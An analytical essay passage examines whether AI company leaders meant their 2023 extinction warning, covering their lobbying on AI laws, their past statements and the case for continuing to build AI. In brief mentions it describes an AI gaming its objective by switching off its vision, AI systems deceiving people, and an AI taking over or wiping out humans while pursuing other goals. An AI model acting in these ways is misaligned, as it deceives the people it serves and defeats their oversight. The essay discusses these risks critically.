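Most of these accusers had interests of their own. LeCun worked for the largest company giving its models away. Andreessen sat on its board, and his firm invests in startups. Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic supports limits on exporting them to China. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*, published in The Star in December 2023, described technology leaders on both sides of the open-source dispute as lobbying hard for rules that would favour them.

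None of this makes the accusers wrong. If it did, the executives' own financial interests would be enough to refute the warning about extinction.

### Blocking rivals or avoiding rules

LeCun, Ng, Andreessen and Sacks accuse the companies of wanting too much regulation in order to shut out competitors. Other critics accuse the same companies of asking for regulation in public and fighting it in private. People often make both accusations together, but the two conflict, because a company that hopes a strict law will keep out its rivals has no reason to lobby for a weaker one.

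The term "regulatory capture" hides the conflict because it can cover both. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it by its result, as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. The 17 experts they interviewed worried mainly that AI companies' influence would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The first two worries are nearly the opposite of LeCun's. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems lawmakers discuss, and the extinction statement was plainly an attempt at that. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies' talk of capture is sincere, because an accusation of capture can itself serve a business interest.

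The two accusations can both be true if a company supports rules that require what it already does and resists anything stricter. The company then gains a reputation for responsibility, and any extra cost falls on competitors that do less. This strategy is harder to detect than simple support or opposition, and detecting it requires checking which provisions each company accepted.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began lobbying on the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained European Commission records through freedom-of-information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials at a meeting that they were worried the law would classify general-purpose AI as "high risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. That September the company argued in a seven-page paper that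 "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (GPT-3 was the model that preceded ChatGPT). OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. It set separate, lighter duties for the makers of large general-purpose models, which OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but opposed any proposal to make those measures a legal minimum.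 OpenAI replied that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI may not be solely responsible for the result.

These documents are easy to overinterpret. The "high risk" category mostly covered uses such as hiring, and GPT-3 was not capable of causing human extinction. An executive could sincerely think that GPT-3 needed little regulation and that a far more capable successor would need a licence. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested licensing or registration only for models above a capability threshold. Six days after the hearing, he and two colleagues wrote in a post on superintelligence that companies and open-source projects below a significant threshold should be free of such burdens. That was more generous to small competitors than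 Andreessen's talk of a cartel suggests, though OpenAI would have had a lot of influence over where the threshold was set.

Altman's later change of position is harder to defend. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to a Future of Life Institute review of the companies' public statements. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency to grant and revoke licences to build powerful systems. The models had become much more capable in the meantime. By the reasoning of his 2023 testimony, that should have made a licence more necessary.

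He may have changed his mind, perhaps because Chinese developers were catching up, and he may also have adapted to his audience. In 2023 a Democrat chaired the hearing and senators from both parties were interested in a new agency, but in 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House wanted fewer rules. Neither explanation fits a steady plan to build a regulatory barrier.

OpenAI was consistently unenthusiastic about regulation in California. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that Congress should handle the subject. A year later, while legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter urging him not to adopt rules that might drive startups out of the state. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, but Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called it "filled with misleading garbage" about the bill.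 Andreessen had also warned that regulation would hurt startups when he accused the big companies of wanting it.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI both asked for regulation and fought it. The evidence that it wanted regulation to block rivals consists mostly of the licensing proposal of May 2023. OpenAI was already resisting European rules before Altman called for American ones, a slightly different order of events from the one critics usually describe.

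### Google

If a fixed compliance cost helps the biggest firms, Google should want it more than anyone. Its parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so the hypothetical $20 million would be roughly 0.006% of that. But Google has mostly lobbied against strict rules on AI developers. In Brussels, according to Perrigo, it argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. It also objected to SB 1047. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that bill for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed the Chamber of Progress as an opponent and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. Google supports both trade groups.

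Google worked against the kind of regulation that Hassabis recommended. This is ordinary corporate behaviour, and it contradicts LeCun's accusation that the signatures were a bid for favourable regulation. It supports the opposite accusation, that Hassabis did not really want regulation, only if he speaks for Google. That is doubtful, because he runs only one part of the company and Pichai did not sign the extinction statement. Google's opposition suggests a divided company more than a dishonest signature.

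### Anthropic

Anthropic's record is the most disputed, because it has supported more regulation than its competitors and has also tried to weaken some of it.

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that the law should require powerful models to be tested and audited, and to meet set standards before release. A year later California legislators were considering SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans and would have let the state sue those that did not take reasonable care. Musk supported the bill, but Anthropic said it would do so only with amendments. Among other things, Anthropic wanted the state to be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it opposed a new state agency to set and enforce safety standards.

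Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic's approach "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". He objected that the proposed amendments would have sent the bill back through several committees, any of which could have stopped it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to focus the bill on frontier safety and move it away from methods that could not adapt to a fast-changing field.

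Legislators accepted most of what Anthropic had asked for. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Critics count eight of the company's nine requests as met at least in part, and point out that Anthropic still did not send a formal letter of support. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. According to KQED, he criticised its narrow focus on the largest models in his veto message. That same focus had protected small companies from the bill's requirements.

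Amodei told KQED in 2025 that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the precise tests it required would have gone out of date too quickly. This objection is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, because if AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, a law that mostly punishes companies afterwards comes too late. Anthropic's amendments do not fit Sacks's theory either. A company that wanted a barrier to competitors would have welcomed a powerful agency and detailed tests, but Anthropic tried to remove them, which made the bill cheaper for its competitors to comply with too.

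SB 53 required much less. It made large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, without telling them what standards to meet. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it. By then, legislators had weakened it to satisfy opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies keep assessments of risks from internally used models out of public view, among other changes. The committee does not say who asked for each change. KQED linked to a Politico article that attributed the revisions to apparent input from OpenAI and others.

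Legislators also added a revenue threshold to spare smaller startups. The threshold was $100 million in an earlier analysis by the same committee, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported the exemption and "in fact proposed an early version of it". He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, far too high for it to benefit from the exemption. Its proposal is the best evidence against Sacks, because a company trying to crush startups with regulation would be unlikely to suggest exempting them.

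SB 53 does fit the subtler theory that Anthropic favours rules it already follows. Amodei told KQED that the required testing and disclosure was "something that Anthropic actually already does". He also said that he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", so he plainly had the charge in mind. But the law does little to hurt large rivals, because OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks and the maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial for companies of their size.

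The critics' clearest example is New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Clark warned that its multimillion-dollar fines could endanger smaller companies. Supporters of the bill replied that it covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing, which excluded nearly everyone except the leading laboratories. Clark's warning was at best misleading, and Andreessen and Sacks use the same argument against Anthropic.

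Some critics also allege that Anthropic's representatives opposed mandatory safety frameworks in private meetings with European officials. That allegation relies on unnamed sources, so it deserves less weight than the company's public letters on SB 1047.

### State laws and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed most clearly over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. That spring Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

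Amodei has also said he prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. He explained in October 2025 that he objected to the ban because it would have blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". Anthropic's critics reply that the standard he proposed covered only transparency, which is less than he had asked the Senate for in 2023. That is true, but a company that wanted no rules would have supported the ban. President Trump revived the effort in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

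The same division appeared in election spending. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in funding. It supports candidates who want light national rules and opposes those who favour strict state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

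Brockman gave the money personally, so his donation is only indirect evidence about OpenAI and weak evidence about Altman's motives. Still, in 2023 Andreessen warned of a cartel of large AI companies protected by regulation, and two years later his firm and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were paying for the same campaign against regulation. It is hard to believe that both thought strict rules would make OpenAI richer.

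Anthropic's $20 million gift can be read as sincere or selfish. It was a lot of money to spend on making its own industry more regulated, and it annoyed an administration that was also a customer. But the sum is small for a company with billions in revenue, and it could be a good investment if the rules Anthropic favours cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

### The proposals of 2026

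By July 2026 all three executives were asking for regulation again, now in detail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans, which they had published within five weeks. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Altman wanted an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

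Hassabis preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first voluntarily submit models for testing for dangerous abilities, up to 30 days before release. Formal rules could follow once the tests had proved reliable.

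Axios also reported the familiar worry that the large laboratories already have the lawyers and security teams to handle certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. All three plans target a small class of very powerful models, which reduces the danger for startups but not for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Altman's plan comes closest to what LeCun feared in 2023, because a company without a certificate might be unable to sell its product. Hassabis's plan carries nearly the opposite risk, that a body dependent on the laboratories for money, and at first for voluntary cooperation, may be reluctant to fail them.

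Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics at George Washington University, made a similar objection after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Unlike Sacks, Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying", and does not extend the same trust to Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf concludes that Amodei's plan consists of "proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because the government would require every company to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has.

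Karpf's most detailed criticism is of Amodei's idea of placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs there. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

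The argument about pay is persuasive and would apply to almost any inspector with the skills to work at a frontier laboratory. Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei thinks the industry can be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei had asked that summer for a federal agency that could stop his own company from releasing a model, and Karpf himself lists mandatory outside evaluation among the September proposals.

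An agency of that kind would also burden Anthropic more than the transparency laws it had supported. The federal government had already intervened over the company's Fable and Mythos models that summer, so Amodei knew that it might use such a power. A delay would hurt Google less, because Google could rely on its advertising income, while Anthropic has little to sell except its models.

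## The view that the executives believed what they signed

A chief executive can want publicity and convenient rules and still fear the product. Better evidence of whether Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meant the extinction statement comes from what they said before 2023 and in private, and from how consistent their statements are.

### What a signer had to believe

The headlines about the sentence suggested a stronger claim than it made. To sign it honestly, a person had to think the risk of extinction from AI was big enough to deserve the kind of attention that pandemics and nuclear war get, but not that extinction was likely. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have signed in good faith, because that chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an average of eight million deaths.

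Schneier signed the statement even though he does not think AI could cause human extinction. He took the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered "a really low bar", and later admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". If a careful security expert could sign without believing that AI might cause extinction, a busy chief executive could have done so too.

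This makes the three executives easier to defend against a charge of lying, but it also makes the defence less valuable. Signing did not express a belief that AI would kill everyone, so it does not help a critic to argue that a man who believed this would stop building it. But Altman and Amodei have both made much stronger claims elsewhere, and it is fair to ask whether they believed those.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

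Suppose a non-profit invites 200 AI executives to sign, and 100 of them sincerely think the risk deserves the world's attention while the other 100 do not. Perhaps 90 of the sincere executives sign, and their lawyers stop the other 10. Perhaps 60 of the insincere ones also sign, because signing is easy, commits them to nothing and puts their names beside Hinton's and Bengio's. Of the 150 signers, 90 are sincere, so a signature raises the probability that an executive is sincere from 50% to only 60%.

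Now suppose that half of the sincere signers had said the same thing in private before it could have benefited them, and that only a tenth of the insincere ones had. That leaves 45 sincere signers and 6 insincere ones. An executive who signed and has such a statement on record has a 45 in 51 chance of being sincere, or about 88%.

These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks nearly every executive would sign anything could choose worse ones. What matters is how much more often sincere people do the thing than insincere people. A signature scores badly on that measure, and a frank private remark scores better. Best of all is a costly signal, an act that a sincere person would find worth its price and an insincere one would not, such as giving up a profitable product because it seemed dangerous. (Whether the companies ever did so is a separate question.)

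The second step of the calculation also depends on the speaker having had nothing to gain from the private remark. An insincere person who already wanted something from the listener would have been much more likely to make it.

### Altman

Altman wrote the most alarming early statement of the three. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in startups. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He argued that a machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He wrote that surviving the development of such a machine "may not be possible".

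He could not say whether the danger was ten years away or a hundred. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such machines would be very dangerous and then assume they would arrive only in the far future or never.

This goes well beyond what the extinction statement required, and Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote it. Within three months, though, he was thinking about starting one. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a newsletter issue of documents from the two men's later court fight, reproduces the email in full. Altman wrote that since AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project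 for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like startup employees if it worked. He also promised to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

The email does not mention extinction, but people rarely wonder whether they can stop a technology they think is harmless. It seems to be the kind of private statement that should raise a reader's confidence from 60% to 88%.

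Altman's email to Musk is only weak evidence of sincerity, because Altman was asking him to back a project and Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before, as the Future of Life Institute notes. An ambitious person with no fear of AI might have written much the same email. If 50% of sincere people and 40% of insincere people would have sent it, the email raises the probability that Altman was sincere from 60% to only about 65%.

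Altman said similar things to audiences who had less reason to want to hear them. At a technology conference in June 2015, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though some great companies would come along first. Critics have quoted the remark ever since. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reported that Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The investment is some evidence that he believed his warnings, though weak, because investors also hope to make a return.

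A second email to Musk, dated 24 June 2015, is more awkward for Altman. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the new laboratory. He also wrote that Musk's public support would be "really helpful for recruiting", even if Musk could give little time. The two had been planning a letter calling for regulation, and Altman suggested releasing it only once the laboratory was under way, with a message saying roughly that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

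That wording would have slightly misled the public by implying that building AI had led Altman to think about constraints, when he already had the letter in mind. This is minor image management, and someone with no interest in safety is unlikely to have planned the letter at all. But it shows that Altman was thinking from the start about how his concern would look, which is a reason to discount his public statements about risk somewhat.

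Two of Altman's co-founders were unsure what he wanted. In September 2017, during an argument over who should control OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Altman and Musk that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because "we don't understand your cost function". They said that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI [artificial general intelligence] truly your primary motivation?" In the same email, they credited Altman with standing his ground on the question of who would control AGI in the long term, which they had been ready to ignore.

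In 2023, Altman was running the best-known AI company in the world and still warning of catastrophe. He described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and wrote in an OpenAI post that the company would proceed as if the risks were existential. His later statements were calmer. The Future of Life Institute points to his November 2023 remark that he did not expect extinction, and to his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which predicted that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". When a Fox News interviewer asked what would happen if the tool decided to take over, Altman said that society already knew how to deal with things more capable than any one person, as long as no person or company had vastly more power than everyone else.

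The change is hard to reconcile with the 2015 post, in which Altman argued that people should worry even though the technology seemed distant. Ten years later it was much closer. Perhaps he had sincerely become more optimistic after seeing that ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked. Running a company that needed investors, customers and friendly politicians could also have made optimism more comfortable.

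In 2026 Altman moved back towards alarm. He wrote in April that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He published this between a firebombing and a shooting near his property (which OpenAI said was unrelated), and shortly after the New Yorker published a long investigation of his leadership. Almost anyone would want to sound sympathetic in those circumstances, and "fear and anxiety" covers a lot more than extinction.

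In May 2026 a jury in Oakland heard a good deal about Altman's honesty in a suit by Musk, which it later rejected (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, testified to a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Ortutay and O'Brien also reported, in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), that Sutskever soon backtracked and supported Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

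Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and she said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026).

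Altman told the court that he considered himself honest. He attributed the board's complaints to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some witnesses against him had reasons to be hostile. Toner had lost her board seat when he came back, and Murati now runs a competing company. But Sutskever wrote his memo years before the trial, and it is hard to dismiss three senior colleagues who described much the same habit.

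None of this reported testimony was about whether Altman believed AI could cause extinction. Murati's story about the safety board comes closest, but it is better evidence of how carefully he handled a product than of what he expected from a much more powerful one. The testimony does give reason to trust his word less in general. If Altman tends to tell people what suits the occasion, his alarming email to Musk is weaker evidence that he was afraid, and his soothing essays are weaker evidence that the fear had gone. The February 2015 blog post is affected least, since he wrote it for a general audience. Altman was probably alarmed in 2015, but it is much less certain what he believed by the time he signed in May 2023.

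### Hassabis

There are no comparable leaked emails about Hassabis's fears. The earliest detailed evidence from DeepMind comes from Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and later signed the extinction statement too.

In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the answer depended heavily on whether that meant within about a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For the shorter period he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028.

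Legg also thought that too few people were aware of the danger, but he was nervous about raising awareness because companies or governments that secretly panicked might start an arms race. That would be an odd thing to say if he were using alarm as publicity. On the other hand, he was speaking to a forum full of people who already feared AI, so agreeing with them was unlikely to hurt his standing there, and he had earlier won a $10,000 prize from an institute with the same concerns.

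Legg's interview is only weak evidence of what Hassabis believed. Hassabis had started a company with a man who openly regarded its goal as the greatest danger of the century, so he must have known the argument well, but he may not have accepted it. In January 2015 both men signed an open letter calling for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, which is a milder position than the one Legg took in the interview.

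Hassabis has been consistent since then. In October 2023 he said the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". In 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, because it could be used for good or be "terribly destructive", and said he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people. In a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, in May 2026, he said humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade and that the public was "right to be concerned". He disagreed with people in the industry who call the risks overblown, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

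Hassabis is also plainly delighted with the work. In a transcript from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Levin asked him how his old plan to solve intelligence and then solve everything else was going, and he replied that its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". Most people who work on something dangerous and useful would feel both fear and enthusiasm, though expressing both in one conversation can look suspicious.

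Hassabis has declined to give a probability of catastrophe, beyond saying that it is not zero and probably not negligible. That is very close to what signers of the extinction statement were asked to believe, and he has never claimed much more. He has also kept saying it while working for Google, whose chief executive, Pichai, prefers another message. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai suggested that the biggest risk "could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's do not. Departing from his employer's tone has probably done Hassabis very little harm, since Google has let him do it for years. Still, little of what he has said is better explained by disbelief than by belief.

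### Amodei

The evidence for Amodei's sincerity begins with his technical work. In 2016, as a researcher at Google, he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the best-known early papers in the field. It described how a machine-learning system could cause accidents if its designers gave it a poor objective or trained it in the wrong conditions. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might turn off its vision.

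Writing a paper like this took months of work in a small and unfashionable subject, so it is better evidence of belief than signing a sentence. But Amodei and his co-authors argued that researchers could study accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. The paper is therefore evidence that they took accidents seriously, which someone could do while thinking extinction was absurd.

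Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several former colleagues. He had been vice-president of research at a leading laboratory, and he gave that up for a company with no product. Defenders reasonably count this in his favour. It would count for more if he had left the field, or if ambitious researchers did not also found companies because they want to be in charge. His departure is good evidence that he cared a lot about how AI was developed and who made the decisions, but weaker evidence of how dangerous he thought it was.

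Amodei gave his own account much later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled that the lack of easy answers about AI's dangers had raised the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building AI, and that a careful company could lower it for everyone. He added that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a founder's explanation of his own motives, written ten years afterwards and less than two weeks after his company's shares began trading, so it deserves much less weight than anything he wrote in 2016. The promise to stop is also hard to test, because Amodei and his colleagues would judge whether their own beliefs had changed.

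Amodei is unusual in having given numbers. In a 2023 podcast interview he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Signers did not have to make claims nearly that strong. These figures have embarrassed Anthropic about as often as they have helped it, because critics who want the company shut down can quote them.

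It is less clear whether the figures measure the risk of extinction, because "really badly" could include a dictatorship, a terrible war or an engineered epidemic that most people survive. In 2023 Amodei warned Congress that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. In 2025 he said Anthropic was mostly worried about threats to "the lives of millions of people", which is a lesser harm than extinction.

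Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence doubt that Amodei believes in it the way they do. They point out that he told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, since even a brilliant machine has to run experiments and get medicines past regulators. Others reply that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" he expects is superintelligence by any ordinary definition. If the doubters are right, he could sincerely put the risk of disaster at 25% and still think a machine takeover fairly unlikely.

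His 25% estimate also seems to conflict with his claim in the November 2026 essay that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. The two are compatible if 25% reflects how he expects the world to act and "very small" describes the risk if it chooses well. A reader may still wonder whether he uses the lower estimate when deciding what Anthropic should do and the higher one when telling governments what to do.

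### What fear was worth before 2023

Even before ChatGPT, these founders may have had commercial motives for some of what they said, because all three companies raised early money from people who were worried about AI. Musk supplied most of OpenAI's first funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent years supporting work on extinction risk, invested in DeepMind through his fund and later led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. A founder who thought the danger was nonsense would have had a financial reason not to tell these investors.

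Concern about safety also attracts staff. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many had joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, hoping that those companies will copy the practice. This is a clever way to influence competitors, but Amodei is also admitting that a reputation for taking the danger seriously helps a company hire some of the most sought-after engineers in the world.

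The funding histories are roughly what one would expect whether the founders' fear was real or fake. A frightened founder would also look for investors and colleagues who shared the fear, because nobody else would accept the restrictions the founder wanted. The histories are a reason to give more weight to what Altman and Amodei wrote when neither was running an AI company, and less to anything a founder told a prospective backer.

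### Acting as if the risk were small

People often hold a belief sincerely without acting on it. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman said this had happened to them while they were negotiating over the future of OpenAI. They realised that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success", because it seemed hubristic, and had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They compared themselves to AI experts who see no safety problem "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

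This was an unflattering private admission from two people who had every reason to seem principled. It describes a state between sincerity and hypocrisy that the publicity and regulation theories leave out. Sutskever, who later signed the extinction statement, would have said at any point that powerful AI was dangerous, but for a while he did not make decisions as though it were true.

OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described a similar gap. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He recalled a night in mid-2023, around the time of the extinction statement, when he and a colleague wondered how to alert people to what was coming after seeing early results from a new kind of model. He also explained that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves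 itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not think the field as a whole should speed up.

An executive who believed the warning could still have a reason to keep building AI if he thought somebody else would build it anyway. Altman made that argument to Musk in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was announced and eight years before Altman signed the warning. Critics tend to treat continued AI development as proof that the executives never believed the warning, but a disbeliever and a believer who accepted this argument would both have continued, so it is weak evidence of what Altman believed.

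## Whether a developer who fears extinction can justify building

Anthropic answers the charge of contradiction in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The company says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, and it calls its decision to develop AI anyway "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic thinks the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than without them.

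The race argument is that others will build the technology anyway, so a careful developer lowers the risk by taking part. Some who reject it are at least as frightened as the executives, and a few have worked for them. They think building AI while fearing extinction is worse than building it while believing the danger is nonsense.

### The case for building

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for building it was so simple that it almost followed from having enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on, and nobody had a way to make them stop. In November he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

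That is a reason for democratic countries to stay ahead of China, but a weaker one for Anthropic to compete with OpenAI and Google, as it does from day to day, since the United States would still lead if Anthropic came third. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, thinks the company has even helped China by advancing the most capable models. Zarkesh (2026) points out in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Chinese developers can train cheaper models on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation.

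Amodei also considers the benefits of AI too large to give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is moving, but it supports building AI eventually much more than building it fast. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

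Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. He has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, so a great reduction would have to be more than a quarter of a percentage point.

The most distinctive part of Amodei's case is the Race to the Top, Anthropic's name for its strategy of leading the market to draw rivals towards its safety practices. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques, and they may copy a responsible practice to avoid losing recruits over it. Detailed public reports on risk also help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he admits "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the company in the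 lead but "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is a large concession, since frightened critics object most to acceleration.

### Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause

The pause letter of March 2023 called for six months without larger training runs. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he thought, provide plenty of useful evidence about what goes wrong.

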